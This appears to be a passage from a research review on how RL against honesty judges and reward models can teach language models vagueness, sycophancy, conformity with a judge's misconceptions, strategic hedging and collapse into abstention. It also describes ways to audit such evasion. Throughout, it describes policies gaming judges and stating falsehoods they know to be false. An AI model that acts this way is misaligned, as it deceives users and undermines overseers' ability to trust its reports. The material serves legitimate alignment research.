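A policy can also avoid being caught in an error by making broader claims, without expressing doubt. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) defines vagueness as making many unspecific claims in place of a few specific ones. In its example, a specific answer about exercise explains that it reduces visceral fat and so lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes. A vague answer lists better body composition, health and well-being, which would be hard to prove wrong even though the answer contains no "perhaps" or "might".

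They tested vagueness on 100 questions, most of them about research on language processing, where a useful answer has to be specific. A language model rewrote each answer to make it vaguer, then rewrote the vague version to make it specific again, so both versions had been rewritten and differed mainly in vagueness. Three people compared each pair, and their majority choice was the standard.

Four reward models chose the vague answer more often than people did, and they disagreed with the human majority on slightly more than half of the pairs. Three general-purpose models used as evaluators, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also favored vague answers more than people did. All four reward models learned from the same preference data, so they are weaker evidence than four independently trained models would be. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague statements are penalized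 less in such data because they are harder to falsify, but they didn't test this directly.

Other judges have the opposite weakness and favor detailed answers. Zhou and colleagues added numbers and technical terms to the worse of two answers and removed them from the better one. This overturned 75.1% of the correct verdicts of Auto-J-13B, another model trained for judging, but only 1.7% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. The two results are compatible if a judge treats either breadth or detail as a sign of thoroughness. Neither study asked judges to look for false statements. Vagueness also helps an answer pass an honesty judge, because a vague answer contains little that the judge could call false.

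### Agreement with the user

People often state a belief when they ask about it, and the policy can earn reward by endorsing it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied this in the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. They assembled 266 misconceptions, about half from *TruthfulQA* and a podcast on health myths and the rest from GPT-4, and sorted them into eight levels of difficulty by the probability Claude 2 assigned to each being true. The levels therefore roughly track a judge's prior. At the hardest level, the falsehood seemed most plausible and its correction most surprising.

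In the test, a user stated a misconception and asked for a comment, and the reward model scored a reply that persuasively endorsed it against one that corrected it. The researchers used a related reward model to help pick each endorsement from 4,096 attempts. The endorsement scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the endorsement, but at the hardest level the endorsement scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also chose the explained correction less often as the difficulty rose.

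Sharma and colleagues then tested the effect of optimizing harder against the reward model. A model instructed to be sycophantic wrote up to 4,096 replies to each misconception, and the reward model picked the best. Choosing from more replies made the winning reply more truthful on average, but on the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the winning replies still endorsed the falsehood. A selector that picked a truthful reply whenever one was available would have reduced this to about 25%.

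Newer reward models have the same weakness. Fein and colleagues tested five of them on questions where the model had ranked the right answer first, this time adding a user's wrong suggestion to the question. The models then preferred the wrong answer in 24–63% of cases. They evidently had the knowledge to reject it, so giving a reward model more knowledge may not be enough to fix this.

In the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues, general-purpose evaluators chose the more sycophantic of two answers about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The study's reward models were much closer to the human rate. The questions expressed opinions, such as that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques, so the results show a preference for flattery and agreement more than an acceptance of false claims.

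Sharma and colleagues also found that agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred in Anthropic's training data. This suggests that human feedback teaches models to agree. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed that dataset (HH-RLHF) and two others, separating cases where the user was right from cases where the user was wrong. The table gives the share of answer pairs in which the preferred answer agreed more with the user, minus the share in which it agreed less, in percentage points. A positive number means that people tended to prefer agreement.

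| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Contested factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +9.8 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +7.8 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | +1.1 | −2.3 |

The preference for agreement is modest overall, and much of it comes from cases where the user was right. It also depends on who gave the feedback and how. Voters on Chatbot Arena, which is open to the public, strongly favored agreement with invalid moral claims, while Community Alignment's raters, who came from five countries, slightly favored disagreement. A reward model could still learn to favor agreement from cases where the user was right and then favor it when the user is wrong, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train one to test this.

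They tested whether a judge's instructions can create the same pressure. They picked 20 values that seemed likely to favor sycophancy, such as supportiveness, and had Claude write grading instructions for each. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After 1,000 steps of GRPO with such instructions, a small Llama model agreed inappropriately in 39.88% of cases, compared with 36.93% when the instructions favored the opposite values. The effect was small but went in the same direction for all 20 values, whereas randomly chosen values produced differences in both directions. A developer who adds a line about tact to an honesty judge's prompt should therefore check whether the judge has become more tolerant of falsehoods.

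Choosing the judge that agrees least with users also has a drawback. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions along with a suggestion that contradicted their initial answer. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78%. When the source of the suggestion was described as trustworthy, the figures were 27% and 98%. Half of the suggestions were correct, so Opus 5 also rejected correct ones. These models were answering questions, not judging, but a judge with the same habit could reject the evidence for a surprising truth as well as a user's misconception.

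### Three answers about the Riemann hypothesis

An expression of doubt leaves the surprising claim in the answer, where the judge can still find it and call it false. A broad answer removes the claim. The difference is easy to see in three replies to somebody who asks whether anyone has proved the Riemann hypothesis:

- Plain: "Yes, Levent Alpöge published a proof in November 2026."
- Doubtful: "I'm not entirely sure, but I think Levent Alpöge published a proof in November 2026."
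- Broad: "The Riemann hypothesis has inspired generations of mathematicians, and AI is now contributing to remarkable progress on it."

The table predicts how three kinds of judge would score them, based on the experiments above. Nobody has measured these scores.

| Reply | Honesty judge with outdated knowledge | Honesty judge with a current reference answer | Reward model that has never seen the proof |
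|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Usually flags it | Accepts it | Low score |
| Doubtful | Flags it about as often, or more | Usually accepts it, but may mark it down for the doubt | Lower score |
| Broad | Accepts it | Accepts it if it only looks for falsehoods; rejects it if it requires an answer | Probably the highest score of the three |

The least certain prediction is how the outdated judge would grade the doubtful reply, because EMBER's judges graded correctness, and a judge of honesty might be more lenient towards a speaker who admits doubt. Some judges can reward hedging. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to caption images, penalizes excessive hedging because a model could otherwise use it to game the judge. The penalty applies only beyond a certain allowance, so ordinary uncertainty is not penalized.

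Conforming usually earned more than hedging in the payoff calculations, but the broad reply could earn more than conforming. If the outdated judge accepts the broad reply 95% of the time, that reply earns 0.85 at a penalty of 2, compared with 0.7 for the popular falsehood. A policy could then get the highest reward without stating anything false. Because the broad reply contains no hedging words, a developer who counted phrases like "I'm not sure" might conclude that the policy had become more confident.

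The result would change if the user wrote, "The Riemann hypothesis is still unsolved, isn't it?" A judge that favors agreement would have another reason to reward the popular falsehood, and the broad reply might no longer score highest. A plain correction would do worst here because it contradicts both the judge and the user. Sharma and colleagues' results suggest that adding an explanation would help, but less so when the judge finds the claim very improbable.

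A developer can replace these predictions with measurements by testing all three forms of each surprising truth in the audit, with and without a user's mistaken belief, and using the average reward of each form in place of the assumed 0.3. The results for form may apply well beyond the tested questions. In all eight of Yue and Vance's training runs, a policy whose grader rewarded long answers also gave longer answers to new questions.

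## What reinforcement learning does with wrongful penalties

The reward calculations show which reply scores highest, but training doesn't always teach a policy to give that reply. Nobody appears to have trained a policy against an honesty judge with a known misconception. The closest experiment is in *TruthRL*, which rewarded the policy with 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer, and one of its verifiers was crude.

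### A verifier that left the model almost silent

Researchers at Meta and two American universities trained a small Llama model with GRPO to answer factual questions, using up to 50 retrieved web pages per question. In one run, a larger language model compared each answer with a reference answer. In another, a simple rule checked the answers.

| | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
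| Before training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Trained with a language model as verifier | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| Trained with a rule as verifier | 0% | 3.6% | 96.4% |

*TruthRL* reports the share of wrong answers and a truthfulness score, which is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones. The score was 37.2 with the language model and −3.6 with the rule. Adding the share of wrong answers to the score gives the share of correct answers, which fell from almost half before training to zero after training with the rule.

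The paper doesn't describe the rule or count its mistakes, but rules of this kind usually compare the text of two answers. In one of the paper's examples, a model was asked how many times the singer Lizzo had won the Grammy for Album of the Year, and it answered 0. The reference answer was a sentence explaining that she had been nominated twice but had never won. The language model judging the answer accepted it, but a text comparison would probably have rejected it. The collapse therefore probably happened because the rule rejected many correct answers for their wording. The training algorithm receives the same −1 whether a correct answer is rejected for its wording or because it is surprising.

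Such rejections can encourage a policy to abstain. Suppose it gives four correct answers to a question, two wrong ones and two replies of "I don't know". With an accurate verifier, the group's mean reward is 0.25 and abstaining has an advantage of −0.30, so training discourages it. If the verifier also rejects the four correct answers, the mean falls to −0.75 and the advantage of abstaining rises to +1.73, so training teaches the policy to abstain on a question it answered correctly half the time.

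### Why silence can spread to questions the model can answer

The model also stopped giving answers the rule would have accepted, which is odd because even a crude rule presumably accepts a plain name or number. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible explanation. It studied how penalties for errors can make a model stop answering entirely.

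In their theory, the policy first decides whether to answer at all. It answers with probability p, which depends on an internal score v:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-v}}$$

Let m be the average reward for answering, which is (1+λ)q − λ for a question the model gets right with probability q. The reward pushes v up if m is positive and down if m is negative. Developers usually add a second force, an anchor that penalizes the policy for moving away from the original model. The anchor's strength is β, and the original model's score is v₀. The combined push on v is

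$$p(1-p)\,\big[\,m - \beta\,(v - v_0)\,\big]$$

The factor p(1−p) multiplies both forces. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time and about 0.0001 when it answers 0.01% of the time. The reward has less effect as answers become rare, which makes sense because a model that seldom answers gets few verdicts on its answers. The anchor's pull weakens at the same rate, though one would expect it to strengthen as the model moves further away.

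The anchor is weak because it subtracts little reward for complete silence when distance is measured in the usual way, by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the original model answered 88% of questions, a model that never answers is 2.12 units away from it. At a typical anchor strength of 0.01, that lowers the reward by about 0.02 points, far less than the model may gain by no longer making mistakes.

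The model stops answering questions it knows partly because it decides whether to answer different questions with largely the same machinery. The fading forces alone wouldn't cause this, because if every question had its own v, the reward would push v up for each question the model usually gets right. In Che and colleagues' main experiment, 80% of the training questions were ones the model usually got wrong and 20% were ones it almost always got right, and the penalty was 4.5. Answering a question the model gets right 25% of the time earns −3.125 points on average, and answering one it gets right 95% of the time earns 0.725. The average over the whole mixture is about −2.36, so the shared part of the decision moves towards not answering. By the time the model could have learned to separate the two kinds of question, it hardly answers either, and both forces have nearly vanished.

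The theory predicts this collapse only when answering everything loses points on average, the questions share a limited signal for deciding whether to answer, and abstaining is a separate action. Che and colleagues avoid the third condition by having the model always answer and report its confidence.

The average reward starts well below zero and rises towards zero as the model stops answering, so a developer could easily mistake the collapse for progress.

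### From always answering to almost never in ten steps

Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, with short general-knowledge questions. The model had to begin with one of two words, meaning "answer" or "refuse", so they could read the exact probability that it would answer. They tracked 500 questions that they had kept out of training, all of the kind the model knew well.

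Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering these questions fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 in all three runs. By the end of training, after 8,000 steps, it was at most 0.00002. The model could still answer correctly throughout training, and was right 94–97% of the time when the researchers forced it to answer.

A control experiment removed the reward signal from the hard questions and changed nothing else. The median for the well-known questions stayed at 1.000 at every check in all three runs, so the penalties on the hard questions had silenced the model on the well-known ones. By the end, the reward's pull on the silent models measured zero and the anchor's pull was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the reward's pull in the control was 108.

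Some of the penalties were wrongful here too, because the grading relied on text comparison. The researchers checked and found that it had wrongly rejected 5–13% of all answers to the hard questions. Correcting this would raise the model's accuracy on those questions from 23% to about 30–35%. With a penalty of 4.5, accuracy must exceed 82% for answering to gain more reward than it loses on average, so the collapse didn't depend on the wrongful rejections.

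A larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, also collapsed within ten steps but later partly recovered. For about 6,000 steps, it answered questions it knew roughly once in 10,000 attempts. It started answering again between steps 6,310 and 7,943. Its median probability of answering a question it knew returned to 1.0, but the mean reached only 0.65, so it was still silent on many of them. This was a single run, and few developers would train a silent model for thousands more steps in case it recovers.

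### How group normalization changes the penalty

These runs used a training method that compares each reward with the average of the others. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group, which Che and colleagues show can cancel the penalty the developer chose. Once answers are rare, a group that contains any answer usually contains just one, among G − 1 abstentions. Its advantage is then

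$$A = \pm\sqrt{G-1}$$

with a plus sign if the verifier accepts the answer and a minus sign if it doesn't. In groups of eight this is ±2.65, whether the penalty is 1 or 9. The penalty behaves as if it were 1, so training encourages any answer that passes more than half the time. Che and colleagues confirmed this by training a small decision unit on top of a frozen model with penalties of 1, 4 and 9.

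They see this as a fault, because a developer who sets a high penalty wants the model to answer only when it is nearly certain. But if some of the penalties are wrongful, it also protects some true answers. The surprising truth in the running example passes 57.25% of the time, so at a penalty of 2 it loses 0.28 points on average, and a policy that maximized its reward would never state it. GRPO, however, pushes the policy towards stating it while such statements are rare, and away from it once they are common. In groups of eight, the two effects balance when the policy states the truth about 29% of the time. This calculation leaves out the anchor and assumes that the policy chooses only between the truth and "I don't know", separately for each question. If it is roughly right, a model asked about the Riemann hypothesis several times would sometimes mention the proof and sometimes say it doesn't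 know.

### Why the same reward worked in TruthRL

With a language model as verifier, training on the *TruthRL* reward made a model more accurate, and the model kept answering questions. Che and colleagues see no contradiction. The penalty there is 1, so group normalization causes no distortion. The retrieved web pages probably also made the model right often enough that answering gave a higher average reward than abstaining.

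The figures from before training narrowly support this. Of the model's answers, 48.8% were correct and 43.5% were wrong, so it gained slightly more than it lost. A verifier that rejected 5.4% of the correct answers would have eliminated the gain. That could be why the rule produced silence and the language model did not, although neither group of researchers tested this.

Another result in *TruthRL* suggests that losing points on average isn't enough to cause a collapse. Without web pages, a Qwen model started with 30.6% of its answers correct and 48.1% wrong, so it was losing points on average. After training, it still answered about a third of the questions, most of them correctly. One possible reason is that the *TruthRL* models reasoned before deciding whether to answer, while the collapsing models had to decide with their first word. Che and colleagues didn't test refusals in free text.

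### How sensitive training is to the size of the reward

Even with accurate checking, changing the penalty can make a cautious model stop answering. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained a small Qwen model on logic puzzles with six penalties, an approach they call Reinforced Hesitation. They used a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the penalties kept their intended size.

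With no penalty, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. Penalties of 1, 2 and 5 brought wrong answers below 2%, and the model abstained mostly on hard puzzles. A penalty of 20 made it abstain on everything. At a penalty of 10, it abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles around step 80 but on only 10% of them by step 300. A developer who stopped the run at step 80 would have concluded that the penalty was too high.

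On competition mathematics, another Qwen model got 11.4% of problems wrong without a penalty and 2.75% wrong with a penalty of 10. The share it got right also fell, from about 89% to 63%, so it lost roughly three correct answers for each error it avoided, even though the answers were easy to check.

When Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 leading models in the prompt that a wrong answer would lose them up to 100 points, the models typically still abstained less than 1% of the time. An auditor therefore can't find out what training with a penalty would teach a model just by describing the penalty in a prompt.

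Changing the reward for abstaining has much the same effect as changing the penalty. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) kept the penalty for a wrong answer at 1 and varied the reward for "I don't know". They trained two small models, Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B, on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams.

| Reward for abstaining | Confidence needed for answering to pay | Granite: correct | Granite: abstains | Qwen: correct | Qwen: abstains |
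|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1% | 0% | 60.6% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4% | 7% | 60.0% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 15% | 78% | 55.7% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% | 100% | 48% | 41% |

Before training, Granite got 46.8% of the questions right and Qwen 67.5%. When abstaining earned 0, answering everything therefore lost points for Granite but gained points for Qwen. When abstaining earned 0.3, answering everything was still slightly better for Qwen. This fits the theory of collapse, although two models and a test set of about 100 questions are weak evidence. If a judge had wrongly flagged only 4% of Qwen's correct answers, Qwen too would have done better by never answering when abstaining earned 0.3.

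A model's behavior before reinforcement learning can matter even more than the reward. On open-ended mathematics questions, Granite originally said "I don't know" 0.03% of the time. With a reward of −0.25 for abstaining, it never learned to abstain, because it hardly ever gave the reply that training could have reinforced. When Jha and colleagues first taught it to say "I don't know" to questions it had got wrong, the same reward led it to abstain 81.2% of the time. Wrongful penalties can therefore reinforce "I don't know" in a model that a developer has already taught to admit ignorance.

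Teaching the task first had the opposite effect on models that search the web before answering. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave 1 point for a correct answer, nothing for a wrong one and a small fixed reward for refusing. With a refusal reward of 0.05, a model scores higher on average by answering whenever it is more than 5% sure. A model trained from scratch still refused 99.9% of the time, although it learned to answer 49.3% of the questions correctly when there was no reward for refusing. It had learned to refuse, which is easy, before it had learned to search. A model first trained on 5,000 worked examples of searching refused only 23.9% of the time, even with a refusal reward of 0.2.

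### Wrongful rejection when the model can't abstain

Training for mathematical reasoning usually offers no reward for abstaining, so wrongful rejections do harm by depriving the policy of learning signal. *TinyV* trained Qwen2.5-7B on 5,000 hard problems with a rule-based verifier and had two language models regrade every answer. On average, the verifier had wrongly rejected about 20% of the answers. Early in training, it found no correct answer for 50% of the problems, when the true figure was 35%. The policy therefore learned nothing from about 15% of the problems, even though it had solved each of them at least once.

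The share of problems with at least one wrongful rejection rose to 46.7% by the end, probably because the policy tried more ways of writing its answers. The researchers then repeated the training with a small language model that rechecked every rejected answer. The policy learned faster, and its final scores changed as follows:

| Test | With the rule alone | With rechecking |
|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math (answers that are hard to check) | 58.6% | 68.7% |
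| MATH | 72.4% | 73.4% |
| Olympiad problems | 31.7% | 32.4% |
| AMC (a school competition) | 44.6% | 43.4% |

Nearly all of the loss was on the kind of answer that the verifier tended to misread. On the other tests, a verifier that wrongly rejected a fifth of the answers did almost no lasting harm, because most correct answers still passed and the policy kept learning the mathematics.

### What follows for a judge with misconceptions

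None of these verifiers was wrong about the world, so the results apply to an honesty judge only by inference. The most direct inference is that a policy will learn to avoid the particular truths the judge flags. What it says instead depends on which other replies it samples.

Suppose the policy answers the Riemann question eight times and the penalty is 1. Five replies report the proof and the judge flags them all, two say "I don't know", and one repeats the popular falsehood, which the judge accepts. The true replies each get an advantage of −0.71, the abstentions +0.71 and the falsehood +2.12, so training reinforces the falsehood three times as strongly as an abstention. With six true replies, two abstentions and no falsehood, each abstention would get +1.73. The policy will therefore probably learn to abstain if it never states the falsehood, but to repeat the falsehood if it already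 does so sometimes.

In a discussion of ethics, Zhang and colleagues warn that if a judge penalizes valid minority views, the policy might learn to reject legitimate questions or to give biased answers with confidence. They didn't test this.

Conformity would also make a general collapse less likely. In the collapse experiments, wrong answers always lost points, so silence was the only way to avoid the penalty. A policy that repeats what a misinformed judge believes earns points on questions where a true answer would be penalized. That raises the average reward for answering, so the policy keeps answering.

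Silence should be more likely to spread to other questions when surprising truths are more common in training. With judge A and a penalty of 2, a truthful policy earns an average of 0.883 points per question, so the theory predicts no general collapse into silence. But a developer might train mostly on recent news, with web search for the policy but not for the judge. By the earlier calculation for a single topic, silence would then score higher than truthful answers across the whole run once surprising truths made up about 74% of the questions at a penalty of 2, or about 9% at a penalty of 9.

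Recovery might be harder than it was for Qwen2.5-7B. On hard questions, a model can use its uncertainty to predict which answers are likely to lose points, so it can eventually go back to answering the rest. A policy that has read the Riemann certificate is as sure of the proof as of any textbook theorem, so its confidence doesn't help it predict the judge's verdict. It would have to use other signs, such as the topic, and might then become evasive about recent mathematics in general.

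Correcting the judge might not undo the damage quickly either, because a policy that rarely states a truth gives the corrected judge few chances to reward it. If the policy states the truth once in 1,000 attempts, 99.2% of groups of eight attempts contain no such statement.

It is less certain that wrongful penalties teach hedging as well as silence. These studies sorted replies into correct, wrong and "I don't know", and none measured whether answers became vaguer. Training would reinforce vague replies only if the policy sometimes produced them and the judge scored them well.

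### Planting misconceptions in a judge

Researchers could test this whole chain by giving a judge false beliefs and then training a policy against it. They would start with perhaps 400 facts that both models know and write a plausible false answer for each. They would then pick 200 of the facts at random and train the judge on invented documents that support the false answers to those. Because the choice is random, the affected facts would be no harder on average than the others. Putting the false answers into an answer key would be simpler, but judges like those of Lee and colleagues might overrule the key.

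Before any training of the policy, the researchers would check that the planting had worked. The judge should give the true answers a low prior, flag them often and accept the false ones, while grading the other 200 facts as before. The policy would then train on half of the affected facts and half of the unaffected ones, mixed with ordinary questions. It should be free to answer in its own words, so that it can hedge. Three further training runs would help to explain the result:

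| Judge in the comparison run | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|
| The original judge, without planted beliefs | How much the misconceptions change the policy |
| A judge that flags as many true answers, but at random | Whether it matters that the errors fall on the same facts every time |
| The judge with planted beliefs, with no reward signal from the affected facts | Whether changes on other questions come from the penalties on those facts |

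The last run copies the control that Che and colleagues used. Each comparison would need several runs and more than one penalty size, since the size can determine whether the model answers cautiously or stops answering.

Afterwards, the researchers would classify each of the policy's replies as the truth, the truth with evidence, a hedge, an abstention or the planted falsehood. They would also ask the policy neutral questions outside the training setup and force it to answer, to check whether it still knew the facts. With 100 trained facts in each group, they could detect a rise in evasive replies from 10% to 30%, which would be about 3.7 times the standard error.

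Testing the policy on facts left out of training would show whether the effect spreads. If the planted falsehoods are scattered over many subjects, the policy can't predict which other facts the judge is wrong about, so its answers should change only on the facts it trained on. If the falsehoods all concern one subject, such as the history of one country, the policy could learn to be evasive about the whole subject. Running both versions would help show whether the policy has memorized individual verdicts or learned a general habit of evasion.

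Restoring the original judge halfway through some runs would show how long the policy takes to return to giving true answers. A planted belief may be easier to dislodge than one the judge learned from thousands of web pages, so the researchers should also include some natural misconceptions found by auditing the judge. If the policy kept stating the flagged truths for thousands of steps, even though other replies earned more reward, there would be much less reason to worry about honesty judges.

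## Telling learned evasion from real uncertainty

Suppose that after training, a policy with web search answers the Riemann question with "There have been recent claims of a proof, but the matter is still under discussion." It may have found only a muddled news report and be unsure, or it may have found nothing and be guessing. It is evading the question only if it has read the certificate and is sure of the proof.

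A hedge alone is weak evidence of doubt. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) compared the hedges that language models add unprompted with the accuracy of their answers. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%. The wording separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) found a closer connection between wording and accuracy in a Qwen model, which was right in 79.9% of the answers it worded as certain, 41.7% of those it worded as likely and 28.3% of those it worded as unsure. But 67% of its answers contained no such words. An auditor therefore has to measure the policy's belief separately and compare it with the wording.

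### Measuring what the policy believes

The auditor can start by forcing a definite answer: "Has anyone proved the Riemann hypothesis? Answer yes or no, and guess if you are unsure." The policy needs the same search results it had when it gave the vague reply, or the test will measure a different state of knowledge. Forcing works even on models that almost always abstain, since such models in the abstention experiments were still right about 95% of the time when they had to answer.

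Some forced answers are lucky guesses. If a policy knows a share k of the answers and guesses evenly among c options on the rest, its forced accuracy is

$$a = k + \frac{1-k}{c}$$

Guesses on yes-or-no questions are right about half the time, so 90% accuracy means that the policy can answer about 80% of the questions without guessing. If the answers are names or numbers, guesses rarely succeed, so the accuracy needs no correction for guessing.

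A policy that has learned to conform may still do so when forced to answer, so its accuracy on forced answers can understate what it knows. Indirect questions help. For example, mathematicians have proved many theorems by assuming the Riemann hypothesis, and the auditor can ask whether one of these theorems still depends on an unproved assumption. If a policy denies that the hypothesis has been proved but says the theorem no longer depends on an unproved assumption, it probably knows about the proof.

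The next step is to repeat the forced question in new conversations, with different wordings. *Don't Pick a Winner* warns that one failed answer doesn't show that a model lacks the knowledge, because the model can still answer correctly when prompted differently or sampled again. If the policy answers "yes" in 18 of 20 conversations, its underlying rate of "yes" answers is probably between 70% and 97%.

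In judging whether a policy believes the right answer, how often it gives that answer matters more than whether it ever does. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) counts an error as recoverable if any tested version of the question produces the right answer, and it notes that testing more versions can change the classification. This is reasonable for finding errors that a better prompt might fix. It is too lenient as a test of belief, because a policy that guesses at random on a yes-or-no question will be right at least once in five attempts 97% of the time.

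The auditor can then ask for a probability. A policy that has 60% confidence in the proof may output "yes" every time because that is its best guess, and only a stated probability would reveal its uncertainty.

However, stated probabilities are also an imperfect measure of uncertainty. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had eight models answer questions and rate their confidence. Each model later saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a fictitious user or say "I don't know". The ratings predicted this choice better than they predicted correctness, by an average of 0.16 on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

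In four models that answered without reasoning first, Kumaran also recorded the probability the model assigned to each answer option. These probabilities predicted correctness better than the ratings did. When Kumaran statistically removed the part of the ratings that overlapped with the probabilities, the remainder still predicted whether the model would stand by its answer (a median of 0.64) but no longer predicted whether the answer was right (0.49). The ratings evidently also reflected something like willingness to commit to an answer.

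Training against a misinformed judge might reduce this willingness. The policy could then report 50% for a true answer it still picks every time it is forced to choose, and its evasion would look like honest doubt. Kumaran didn't study models trained this way, so this is an inference, but it is a good reason to give repeated forced answers more weight than a stated probability. The computed probabilities are a useful third measure in models that don't reason, but in reasoning models they predicted correctness better than the ratings in only three of seven comparisons.

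### Comparing the belief with the ordinary answer

If the policy answers "yes" in 19 of 20 forced answers and puts the probability at 95%, but its ordinary answers refer only to "recent claims", that wording understates its confidence. If it answers "yes" in 11 of 20 and puts the probability at 55%, the same wording fairly reflects its uncertainty.

This comparison requires a measure of how much confidence the wording conveys. Automated audits often count hedging words. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026), for example, describes an auditor that searches for contested claims a model states without a hedge. Such a count misses broad replies that contain no hedging words. It is better to show the reply to several people and ask how likely they think it is that a proof exists. If they say 40% and the policy's belief is 95%, the reply understates that belief by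 55 points.

This is hard to automate. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, a report from Anthropic's fellowship program for safety researchers, describes an attempt to detect vagueness by measuring how much a reply helped another model predict facts from web searches. Different predictor models gave inconsistent results, and the measure did not correlate with a well-known ranking of chatbots.

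People also disagree about partial concessions. *Beyond Social Pressure* (Au and Noronha, 2026) tested whether models abandoned a position when a user challenged it with philosophical arguments. Two people labelled whether the model had conceded anything in 30 of the replies, and they agreed on only 70% of them. Most disagreements were over partial concessions, the cases that matter most in an audit of hedging.

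### A comparison before and after training

A single vague answer may reflect a habit unrelated to surprise. The auditor therefore needs two groups of claims, one surprising to the judge and one not, on which the policy is equally accurate before training when forced to answer. The auditor tests both groups again after training. Matching the groups on accuracy after training instead would wrongly exclude claims that training had caused the policy to forget or disbelieve.

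The figures below are invented. They assume that the answers are names or numbers, so that lucky guesses are rare.

| | Ordinary truths, before | Ordinary truths, after | Surprising truths, before | Surprising truths, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Right when forced to answer** | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| **Ordinary answer:** | | | | |
| States the truth plainly | 85% | 82% | 80% | 35% |
| Hedges | 9% | 12% | 12% | 42% |
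| Abstains | 3% | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| States a falsehood | 3% | 3% | 5% | 20% |

Plain statements of the truth fall by 3 points on ordinary claims and by 45 points on surprising ones. General caution can't explain this 42-point difference. With 200 claims in each group and one answer to each, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 31 to 53 points.

Of the 45 lost points, 30 became hedges and 15 became popular falsehoods. The policy now states a falsehood on 20% of the surprising truths, but it gets at most 10% of them wrong when forced to answer. So on at least half of the questions where it states a falsehood, it gives the right answer when forced, which means it is probably lying by Ren and colleagues' definition.

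Before training, the policy hedged on 12% of the surprising truths, and it could have gotten most of those wrong if forced to answer. After training, it hedges on 42%, but at most 10 of those 42 percentage points can be claims it gets wrong when forced. It can therefore answer correctly in at least 76% of the cases where it hedges, so a hedge is now a poor sign that it can't answer correctly.

This change would raise some honesty scores. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) proposes a measure of epistemic honesty that includes the rate at which a model hedges or abstains. On the surprising truths in the table, that rate triples from 15% to 45%. Another part of the measure penalizes unqualified false answers, so it would reflect the extra falsehoods, but there would be no such penalty if all 45 points had become hedges.

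Unreliable labels would make the effect look smaller. If two labelers agree on 70% of answers and make random, independent errors in both directions, each is wrong about 18% of the time. The real difference of 42 points would then appear as about 27. Labelers also shouldn't know which answers came from the trained policy, since they might look harder for evasion there.

### What other results would mean

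| Result after training | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Forced accuracy stays at 90% in both groups, and plain statements fall to 35% on surprising truths only | The policy still knows the surprising truths but avoids stating them |
| Forced accuracy stays at 90% in both groups, and plain statements fall to about 35% in both | The policy has become reluctant in general, perhaps because the penalty is too heavy |
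| Forced accuracy and plain statements both fall to about 40% on surprising truths only | The policy has lost the knowledge, has come to believe the falsehoods, or conforms even when forced |
| Forced accuracy stays at 90%, but repeated answers to the surprising questions agree much less often | Training has made the policy less sure, and its hedges may be honest |
| Plain statements were already at 35% on surprising truths before training | The cause is older than this training run |

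If the policy replaces true answers with popular falsehoods, that suggests the judge accepts those falsehoods. Hedging instead suggests that the judge often flags the falsehoods as well as the true answers, or that the policy never produced the falsehoods.

Even the pattern in the main table doesn't prove that the judge caused the change, because other training data may have affected the same topics. The audit of the judge can help, since it shows which surprising truths the judge flags. Suppose the share of plain statements fell from 80% to 15% on the flagged truths but only to 75% on those the judge accepts. The wrongful flags would then be the most likely cause. If the share fell to 35% on both, either the policy has become evasive about whole topics or something other than the judge is responsible. A second training run without the honesty judge could show which.

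### Whose wishes the policy follows

A policy may avoid a surprising truth out of habit or because it has learned what the judge rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research developed a test for the second possibility in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the automatic grader gave higher scores to one style of code, while users preferred another. In the other copy's documents, the two styles were swapped. The difference between the code the two copies then wrote showed whether the model followed the grader or the users.

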